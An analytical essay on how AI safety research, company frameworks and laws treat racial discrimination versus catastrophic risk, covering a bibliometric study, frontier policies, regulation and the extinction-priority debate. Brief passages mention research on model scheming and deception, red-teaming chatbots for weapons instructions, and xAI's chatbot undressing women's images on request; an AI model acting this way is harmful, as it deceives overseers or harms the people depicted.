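In *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, Silva and Oduro measured how often safety and ethics papers deal with race. They collected the titles and abstracts of papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover general machine learning, three language processing and three ethics. After they dropped papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained.

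A language model sorted each paper by its main focus into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose ethics or safety when the focus was unclear, because a second stage could still remove a paper. That left 8,374 papers. A second model read these with a longer prompt and dropped those that treated ethics or safety as a side note, which left 4,226 papers on ethics and 2,182 on safety. It also recorded each paper's methods, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how it treated race.

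Silva and Oduro drew three predictions from Wynter's theory, and all three held. They predicted that research on racial harm would be absent from the conferences where safety research was growing, that safety researchers would rely on tests of models and rarely on evidence from people, and that papers would describe racial harm as bias even when a safety measure had caused it.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, so it didn't shrink as safety grew. The two groups of papers look very different:

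| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the remaining two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators and applies it to bias, and the other uses Indigenous theories of knowledge to discuss controlling artificial general intelligence. None of the safety papers names Black communities. If they had done so as often as ethics papers did, about 40 would have named them, so chance can't explain the absence.

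98% of the ethics papers don't name Black communities either. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, and 137 of them referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities". Birhane and her colleagues made a similar complaint about AI ethics in 2022.

### How much of the result comes from the definition?

Silva and Oduro define safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because companies' frontier frameworks use it. Under their rules, a study of social bias in language models counts as ethics unless its authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem.

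Suppose a team finds that a reward model penalises answers in African American English. Many engineers would call this a fault in alignment training, and so a safety problem. The team's paper would probably count as ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules, so it would not add to the number of safety papers about race.

They acknowledge that this makes "race research is ethics" partly true by construction, and they offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the labels, because the rules keep most papers about race out of the safety class.

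The vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm is better evidence, since the model coded it separately from the class. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms. However, a paper about bias will naturally use the word "bias".

The best evidence of the three is where the papers appeared, because identifying a conference takes no interpretation. The four machine learning conferences published 76.5% of all the papers but only 30 of the 254 on race, while the three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers and 139 of those on race. Some concentration is expected, since ethics conferences exist for such work. But even among papers on safety or ethics, fewer than 1% of those at the machine learning conferences focused on race, compared with roughly 9% at the ethics conferences. A safety researcher who attends only the big machine learning conferences will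 seldom come across work on race.

Silva and Oduro also checked the labels by running samples through a model from a different company. The two models agreed almost perfectly on which abstracts named Black communities, but much less on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper in the study. They agreed on 85% of papers for that second question, but most papers passed, which makes chance agreement likely. Two coders who each said yes to 77% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Another statistic, less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.79.

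The totals of 2,182 and 4,226 are therefore rather uncertain, though this does little to weaken a finding of zero. One of the two authors also judged the 131 cases on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model in 96, but someone who didn't know the predictions would have been a better judge.

The restriction to titles and abstracts matters more, because the study misses any safety team that tests its model for racial bias and reports the result in an appendix. The study also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. AI companies usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran on a new model, and these cards have often included BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. The zero therefore reflects what safety researchers put in their abstracts, and they may test for more than they mention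 there.

### Where are the papers on catastrophe?

In the same study, Silva and Oduro put only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety class, in the four categories closest to the catastrophes that safety researchers warn about: 14 under scheming and deception, 11 under tests for dangerous capabilities, two under control and one under biological risk. This counts against the view that the field is obsessed with doom. Interpretability, which tries to explain how models work internally, has 761 papers.

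One paper is weak evidence that safety researchers don't care about biological weapons. Much of the work on these weapons appears in company reports and preprints, and each paper had only one main category, so a paper that attacks a chatbot to extract weapons instructions may be listed under "red-teaming". The near-absence of race from abstracts is also weak evidence that these researchers don't care about racism.

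Company policies are better evidence than the conference papers. Companies have built hardly any tests or thresholds for discrimination, but they have built them for biological weapons, a subject on which the conferences published almost nothing.

### Do other studies of the research agree?

Birhane and colleagues had already studied what machine learning researchers value in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). They annotated by hand more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most cited papers at two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. For each paper, they recorded which qualities it praised and whether it discussed possible negative effects, as Birhane describes in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), an early version of the study found that 87% of the papers valued performance,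 more than any other quality. Hardly any discussed possible negative effects. It was therefore normal for machine learning papers to leave out who might be harmed, even before safety became a large part of the field.

When safety is defined more widely, the field looks less focused on extinction but no more focused on race. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers they reviewed into eight types of risk, none of which is discrimination, although their discussion lists "potential biases" among the field's concerns. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, before the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

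Roytburg and Miller also used a wide definition, and Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Silva and Oduro's model gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as ethics, but to only 27% of those they classed as safety. It put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. A figure for "safety research" is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the definition used.

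Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links stay within one camp. They also warn that the links between the camps depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the co-author network itself, in which a few people write papers with many others.

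Roytburg and Miller's test of distance is more convincing. They find that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. That is a real gap, though their word for it, "schism", seems too strong. Co-authorship also can't show which harms people study, since two groups could both study discrimination without working together.

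In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. They included ethics and bias in this category. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing and paid less attention to bias. They report that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias in AI models.

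This matters because companies hold the records of what their models do in use. It is also hard to verify from outside. Strauss and colleagues counted published papers, and they note that a company's internal records can reveal bias, which no firm wants to publicise. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore study bias carefully without publishing its findings.

### Frontier safety frameworks

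Some frontier safety frameworks commit the developer to stopping work on a model that is too dangerous. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. A model rated "High" in any of these needed specified safeguards, and if a model was rated "Critical", OpenAI had to halt development until stricter safeguards were in place.

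METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers with such policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the risks that the twelve policies cover, and ten of the policies list nothing on discrimination.

NVIDIA and Cohere are the exceptions. NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" alongside cyber offence, weapons and manipulation. It gives each model a risk score from one to five. The head of a business unit has to approve a detailed assessment for a model that scores four, and the decision goes to an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, only at a score of five. Cohere covers harm in ordinary use, including outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

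Neither NVIDIA nor Cohere is a typical frontier AI developer. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Simkin, Pope and colleagues state in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) that the company was not developing frontier models at the time. Cohere sells to businesses and governments and describes itself as "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025). A bank that buys a model needs to know whether using it would break lending law, so Cohere has a commercial reason to check. None of the companies with the most capable models had a comparable entry.

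A defender of the other ten can say that they left discrimination out on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines the frameworks as policies on catastrophic risks, and a policy isn't defective because it omits a risk it wasn't meant to cover. Companies may also deal with bias elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, lets models with low or medium frontier risk go ahead under a separate Responsible AI Program.

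This defence is weaker now that legislators use the frameworks as a point of reference, according to the same assessment. The risks the companies chose are becoming the risks the law covers. The frameworks also contain the clearest promises to stop, which a separate programme on bias may lack.

Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks place less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, although both are prominent risks. xAI had a framework that covered malicious use and loss of control, with thresholds based on public tests of dangerous capabilities, but at the end of 2025 its chatbot edited images to undress women on request.

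### The International AI Safety Report

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a regular scientific report on AI risks, which governments asked for after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report's coverage of bias has changed sharply.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on bias by race, gender, age and disability, and noted that AI systems tend towards intersectional bias. It included research on narrower systems because much of the evidence came from them. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept a section on bias and added the newer finding that models can respond differently to users who write in a dialect.

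The 2026 edition has no such section. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after consultation to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the report no longer covers bias, environmental effects, privacy or copyright, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. They see their report as a complement to broader assessments, including the work of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

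Roytburg and Miller accuse "landmark international reports on AI safety" of largely neglecting bias and fairness, and cite the 2025 edition. That edition has a whole section on the subject, so the criticism was unfair to it, but it is a reasonable description of the next edition.

Despite its narrower scope, the 2026 edition still covers some of the critics' concerns, including sexual images made without consent, effects on jobs and the poor evidence from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some critics of the narrow definition also worked on it, including Kasirzadeh as a writer and Alondra Nelson as a senior adviser, though neither necessarily endorses the result.

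Dialect bias in chatbots arguably fits the term "emerging risk" better than the report's scope allows. Researchers discovered it only in 2024, in the most capable models then available, after training had hidden the more obvious prejudice. If emerging risks are those that arise with new capabilities and for which the evidence is uncertain, some forms of bias should qualify.

### Britain and the United States since 2025

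When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

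The new remit therefore keeps some harms that people already suffer but drops the ones that critical race and feminist scholars have mostly studied. The British state still measures bias, though. Ten months after the institute changed its name came the National Physical Laboratory's government-commissioned tests of police face recognition, which revealed the large gap in false matches between Black and white women. Other officials continued the work, without the institute's money or its access to AI companies.

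The changes in the United States go much further. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers in its *AI Risk Management Framework* that "highly secure but unfair systems" are undesirable. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July Trump's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the 2023 framework.

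A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists critical race theory, intersectionality, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it describes as a threat to accuracy. The order applies to government purchases and doesn't forbid companies from testing for racial bias. But a company that wants federal contracts could still decide that it is safer not to run such tests, or at least not to publish the results.

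Another order, from April 2025, may matter more to the people in this dispute. It told federal agencies to give the lowest priority to disparate impact cases, in which a rule looks neutral but harms one group much more than others without sufficient justification. American discrimination law also recognises disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Software usually causes disparate impact, since few developers program a model to reject Black applicants. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal funds.

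Some federal protection remains. A White House memo of April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, including systems that significantly affect people's civil rights.

### New laws on catastrophic risk

American states have begun to regulate frontier AI, mostly for safety in the narrow sense. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The single-incident requirement would probably exclude a hospital algorithm that harmed patients one at a time over several years.

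Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits. An editorial in the Chicago Crusader, a Black newspaper, calls it the first such law in the country but complains that the audits begin only in 2028 and check "only whether the machines might end the world". The editorial contrasts this focus with face recognition, lending and police surveillance in Chicago, and calls for audits that "reach the loan desk and the squad car".

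The complaint about scope is fair, but SB 315 isn't the first American law to require an independent AI audit. Since July 2023, New York City has required one every year for software that screens job applicants. The auditor must compare selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined. The combined comparison can reveal discrimination that separate figures for sex and race would miss, which was Crenshaw's point. Illinois also has a separate law on biased hiring software, HB 3773, in force since January 2026. The editorial says it "only requires that we be told", but the law also makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect.

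The European Union (EU) covers both senses of safety in its AI Act but separates them in its guidance on complying with the Act. The Act defines the "systemic risk" of a general-purpose model to include serious effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice on how developers of the most advanced models can comply. Every signatory has to assess four risks, none of which is discrimination: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

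Discrimination was on the required list in the first draft of the code, in November 2024, but had become optional by the third draft four months later. The final version lists it among examples that a developer should consider when looking for further systemic risks. A developer can comply by considering discrimination and deciding that its model poses no systemic risk of it. The code therefore addresses fundamental rights but leaves the company to judge whether they are at stake.

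### What discrimination law and the AI Act already cover

Someone who lost a job or a flat to a biased algorithm would gain little from a frontier framework anyway. She would look to laws that apply to the employer or the landlord:

| Law | What it requires | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US civil rights laws on jobs, housing and credit | No discrimination by race, sex and other protected characteristics, with or without software | In force, but federal agencies give disparate impact low priority |
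| Illinois HB 3773 | No AI with discriminatory effects in employment, and notice to workers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | No direct or unjustified indirect discrimination; public bodies must consider equality in advance | In force |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | No scraping of photographs to build face databases, and no inferring race from biometric data | In force since 2 February 2025 |
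| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Checks for bias in training data, human oversight and, for many users, an assessment of effects on rights | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

Under these laws, the company SafeRent paid $2.3 million to settle a claim that its tenant scores penalised people with housing vouchers, according to the Crusader. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling requires public bodies to look for bias before anyone proves harm, which is close to what critics want from a safety test.

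The AI Act's high-risk rules would closely fit several cases in this dispute. They cover software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who gets public benefits. An office like the Dutch tax authority would have to assess the effects on people's rights before it used such software. If police used remote face recognition to search for a suspect, two people would normally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acted on it, although national law can exempt the police from this.

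But the EU has postponed these rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to the dates in the table, according to the National Law Review. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans AI systems that make intimate images without consent. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, have applied since August 2025. For now, Europeans have more AI-specific protection against a chatbot that helps to build a weapon than against an AI system that screens their job applications, though ordinary discrimination law covers the second.

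Ordinary discrimination law also has gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) distinguishes illegal outcomes from those that are merely unfair. A hiring tool that rejects people by birth year belongs in the illegal category. One that filters applicants by distance from work can exclude people of colour, but the Forum lists it as unfair and typically legal, while warning that what is illegal varies between legal systems. Illinois has narrowed this gap slightly with HB 3773, which forbids employers to use postcodes as a proxy for race.

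Most of these laws also depend on someone knowing that she has a claim. The patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over could not have known. Even if they had found out, they could not have sued over disparate impact under the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal funds, because the Supreme Court barred individuals from bringing such suits in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Only the government could enforce the rules against disparate impact, and the Justice Department has now dropped its own.

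The largest gap may be bias in general-purpose models themselves. Discrimination law mostly holds employers, landlords and public bodies responsible for their own decisions, and the high-risk rules apply to particular uses. If a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries than men, no employer has made a decision and nobody has deployed a hiring tool. Only the developer could fix the fault for every user, but the EU code lets it decide that the risk isn't systemic, and ten of the twelve frontier frameworks set no threshold for this kind of bias.

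## Why do critics reject putting extinction risk first, and what is the reply?

Companies and legislators who set thresholds for catastrophes but not for discrimination seldom explain why catastrophes should come first. People who worry about extinction argue that preventing it deserves priority even if it is unlikely, because if everyone dies, nobody will be left to correct any other injustice. Critics doubt the probabilities behind this argument, the practice of weighing harms by multiplying their probability by their severity, and often its proponents' motives.

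### What Tegmark and Hinton said

Critics often illustrate the argument with two remarks from 2023. Max Tegmark made the first in a Democracy Now! discussion, *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. Another guest, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, had described false arrests in Detroit. She said Gebru, Buolamwini, Noble and other women had warned of such harms for years, while the "mostly white men" now predicting disaster ignored them. The presenter asked Tegmark whether talk of extinction distracted from those harms.

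Tegmark said he strongly supported everything he had heard from Petty, and strongly disagreed that anyone should have to choose between the two kinds of risk. He compared it to stopping work on cancer because it distracts from strokes. He then said that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. Silva and Oduro quote that remark without the rest of his answer.

Silva and Oduro also leave out Geoffrey Hinton's statement that bias and discrimination already exist and "need to be confronted urgently". He said this in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), while arguing that machines outsmarting and replacing people was a greater danger.

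The full remarks are much more reasonable than the shortened ones, but both men still rank extinction as the worse danger. It is also harder to argue that nobody has to choose when a funder has money for only one project. Petty replied that people in AI ethics had always been willing to cooperate, and that companies had responded by closing their ethics teams.

Margaret Mitchell, quoted in Fortune (2023), was upset that Hinton had not spoken out at Google after the company forced Gebru out, and called it "a privilege" to skip past the discrimination happening now. Hinton told Rolling Stone that colleagues he trusted had disagreed about Gebru's departure. Yoshua Bengio said in a broadcast that such accusations were false in his case because he had worked on the social effects of AI since 2016. These disputes affect whom people trust, but a funder can't use them to judge how much the risk of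 extinction matters.

### The calculation for people alive today

The case for putting extinction risk first can be made by counting only people alive today. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion of them. The expected number of deaths is then 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the probability above 10% within a decade, according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. On his estimate, the expected number of deaths is more than 800 million.

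But no single project could remove the whole risk. Suppose a research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. Multiplying that reduction by 8 billion gives 8,000 expected lives saved. Suppose also that the same money could instead correct a hospital algorithm and save 100 lives for certain. Which project saves more lives depends on the size of the reduction:

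| The project lowers the chance of extinction by | Expected lives saved | Compared with the hospital project |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 times as many |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 80 times as many |
| One in 80 million | 100 | The same |
| One in a billion | 8 | About a twelfth as many |

Lowering the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives whether the risk started at 1% or 10%, so the original 1% does not appear in the table. The starting figure matters only if a project removes a fixed fraction of the risk, because the project is then more valuable when the risk is larger. A funder mainly needs to know how far a project would lower the risk, although people argue in public about whether it is 1% or 10%.

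The amount by which a project reduces extinction risk is the number people know least about. Nobody can observe the same century with and without the project, and there is no reliable way to tell a reduction of one in a million from one in a billion.

A project meant to reduce extinction risk could even raise it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety. It also lists a $500 million investment in Anthropic by companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a supporter of effective altruism. If OpenAI and Anthropic sped up a dangerous race, they did so partly with money from people who wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

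A defender can reply that the expected benefit may be large even when it is uncertain. Suppose a funder thinks an intervention is equally likely to reduce extinction risk by one in 10,000 or by one in a billion. The average benefit is then about 400,000 lives, almost all of which comes from the larger guess. The arithmetic is correct, but it means that whoever makes the most optimistic guess can largely decide where the money goes.

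### Adding future generations

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily or most heavily in present decisions, changes the result. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise have lived later. If humanity survived another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, there would be 100 trillion future people.

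A project that lowers the risk by one in a billion now saves 100,000 expected lives instead of eight. It would match the hospital project even if it lowered the risk by only one in a trillion. Nick Bostrom's estimate, as given by Globaia, is far higher, at 10<sup>58</sup> future digital people. With numbers that large, a funder hardly needs to know how much a project lowers the risk, as long as it lowers it at all.

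Globaia also quotes a 2019 paper in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that people evaluating an action may "simply ignore" its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. On this view, Robert Williams's thirty hours in custody would matter to the decision only if they affected the distant future.

Many people reject longtermism because they think we owe more to people who exist than to people who might. Others think that somebody who is never born has lost nothing. Both groups could still accept the calculation for the 8 billion people alive today, so rejecting longtermism does not by itself defeat the case for putting extinction first. But it does make the unknown size of the reduction in risk important again.

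### Objections to the method

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. They accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they object to how longtermists and effective altruists calculate priorities.

Critics first object that estimates of extinction risk are much less precise than they look. The estimates come from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, not from repeated trials like the coin tosses used to estimate the chance of heads. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* likewise calls it guesswork when AI company employees put the risk at 10% or higher.

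A defender of putting extinction risk first can answer that governments have to prepare for other unprecedented events, such as a large nuclear war, and that a government that spends nothing on a risk has in effect judged it negligible. This is a good reason to make rough estimates of the chance of extinction, but a much weaker reason to trust a claim that one grant would lower that chance by one in a million.

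Müller and Spielkamp also argue that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues similarly cite philosophers who think effective altruism's focus on maximising wellbeing conflicts with movements that start from the standpoint of the oppressed. They want to ensure people living now can have at least minimally good lives.

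The rights objection is strongest against a government that wants to mistreat someone for a greater good. Police may not jail an innocent man to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. The objection gives less guidance to a charity choosing whether to fund audits of face recognition or research on controlling AI agents, since neither grant violates anyone's rights. But a state has a duty to protect the people its own police arrest, and finding a better use for the money doesn't excuse it from that duty.

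Rights can also support putting extinction risk first. If a company believes its research has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it is imposing that danger on billions of people who never agreed to it. Someone could object to this without calculating the expected harm.

The third complaint is that these calculations overlook slow political damage. Müller and Spielkamp describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and governments then can't deal with threats to human survival. They think this is about as plausible as an AI takeover, though they admit that the bias they suspect in longtermist calculations needs further research. Bengio similarly said in the 2023 broadcast that damage to democracy would also make existential threats harder to deal with. People who put extinction first can therefore accept the complaint and include such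 damage in their estimates, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would suggest.

Müller and Spielkamp also accuse both optimists and pessimists of treating superintelligence as inevitable, which leads people to discuss how to control it rather than whether anyone should build it. This criticism describes some company leaders well, but it is unfair to Yudkowsky, whom they cite as a pessimist. He wants everyone to stop developing it, which would be pointless if he thought stopping was impossible.

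### Extinction would also kill marginalised people

Extinction would kill everyone, so a 1% chance of it means at least a 1% chance of death for each person. That is far greater than a Black American's chance of being wrongly arrested after a false face match, given that the public record contains at least 16 such cases nationwide. Anyone who believed the 1% figure would have good reason to put extinction first, whatever their race or income.

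Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone why she thinks so many people who fear extinction are rich, white and male. She said they rarely suffer structural inequality, so they think the biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. That may explain who started worrying, but a nuclear war would also kill poor people.

Extinction would kill everyone, but that doesn't show that its probability is 1%, or that a project funded on behalf of marginalised people would lower it. The other dangers of AI also fall unevenly. A white executive has little reason to fear a false facial recognition match or a benefits investigation, so a safety programme devoted to extinction covers most of what he has to fear from AI. The same programme would leave a poor Black woman exposed to several other dangers. Even if extinction is the greatest danger for both of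 them, she can fairly ask for protection from the rest.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more historical criticism in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. They asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, and traced the goal to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials form the word TESCREAL:

| Ideology | Main idea |
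|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to redesign their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and growth should expand without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform life faster than people can follow |
| Cosmism | Our descendants, some of them digital, should spread through space and remake the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about |
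| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions |

Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, not the much older philosophy that Birhane criticises.

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and connections, and histories of eugenics. It begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged childbearing among people they considered fit and tried to prevent it among others. California, for example, forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979.

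The link to AI is transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted that idea in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky, who had also belonged to the Extropian movement, founded an institute for AI research in 2000, and the founders of DeepMind later found an investor with the help of one of its conferences. Gebru and Torres describe the bundle as a second wave of eugenics, which relies on new technology rather than on controlling who has children, as the first wave did.

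They also argue that the old prejudices survived. They cite evidence such as the community's preoccupation with IQ, its support for Charles Murray (whose work on race and intelligence critics call scientific racism) and 1996 messages in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence.

Critics argue that predictions of paradise and of extinction both encourage companies to build AGI. If the right system would cure every illness and the wrong one would kill everyone, companies can claim that they must build it first. DAIR, Gebru's institute, says in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the people behind the effort to build AGI use the language of safety to evade accountability.

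The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what load it has to carry. Nobody can do the same for a system meant to perform any task under any conditions, because there is no complete list of what to test. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific work, after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres therefore want companies to build systems with a clearly defined purpose. Many people who fear extinction would agree that nobody knows how to show that AGI is safe.

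### Does the origin of the idea matter?

An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial bias, and his views don't make their findings wrong. Likewise, whether people could lose control of a powerful AI system depends on the system and its safeguards, not on what Huxley believed in 1957.

A community's history matters more when the community asks others to trust its judgement. If it has long admired intelligence above other qualities, outsiders have reason to check whether it exaggerates what a very intelligent machine could do. But they would still have to examine its arguments, some of which might be sound.

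The thesis also groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop attempts to build AGI, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is leading one. DAIR quotes Torres's view that effective altruists have visions of the future "more or less identical" to those of accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their long-term visions may be similar, but the two groups would give a government contradictory advice on whether to allow the next large training run.

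People with no obvious connection to the seven ideologies now share the concern about extinction. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The Nation cites the data scientist David Shor, who says 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. The word "could" makes that statement easy to agree with, but few of those voters can have got their concern from the seven ideologies.

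Gebru and Torres can accept this, since they say that many people working on AGI don't hold these views but that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that AI safety leaves out anti-Blackness because of its intellectual roots and that the omission is therefore "not an accident". The history alone is too weak to support this. For instance, Britain's government removed bias from its AI institute's remit in 2025, and that decision has more obvious explanations than Galton's influence.

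### How independent are the warnings?

The 2024 study *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* gives a better reason for caution. Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities of the AI safety community: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

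The community's forums, career advice and research reinforce each other. A student might read about extinction on a forum, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company and then publish research that the forum's readers discuss. If she later tells a forecaster that the risk is 10%, her estimate isn't independent of others on the forum. Ten matching estimates from people who have read the same arguments are much weaker evidence than ten reached separately.

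This doesn't show that the figure is wrong. Climate scientists also read each other's work and train each other's students, but they can check their models against measured temperatures. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, so shared assumptions are harder to correct. AI ethics researchers form a community too, but they can test many of their claims on systems already in use.

Some people close to AI safety share this worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a code that would require researchers to publish material that outsiders could use to challenge their claims.

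### Is the danger only marketing?

Gebru has argued that company leaders exaggerate their systems' power to sell them and avoid regulation. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Altman, Amodei and Musk market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said they lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture.

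David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Donald Trump on AI, uses the same term for nearly the opposite strategy. He accuses Anthropic of spreading fear so that governments will adopt rules that protect established companies from competition. Gebru thinks the companies want too little outside regulation, while Sacks thinks they want too much, so evidence for one accusation doesn't necessarily support the other.

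Companies may well benefit from a reputation for building something immensely powerful. But Big Technology points out that extinction warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt the companies' revenue and their plans to go public. It concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". It also notes that researchers who speak out can gain book deals and podcast appearances, though this doesn't make them wrong.

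The marketing explanation fits some people much better than others. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which is poor marketing for either company. A belief can also be both sincere and commercially useful. People have to look at what the systems do to find out whether the danger is real.

### What the Hugging Face attack shows

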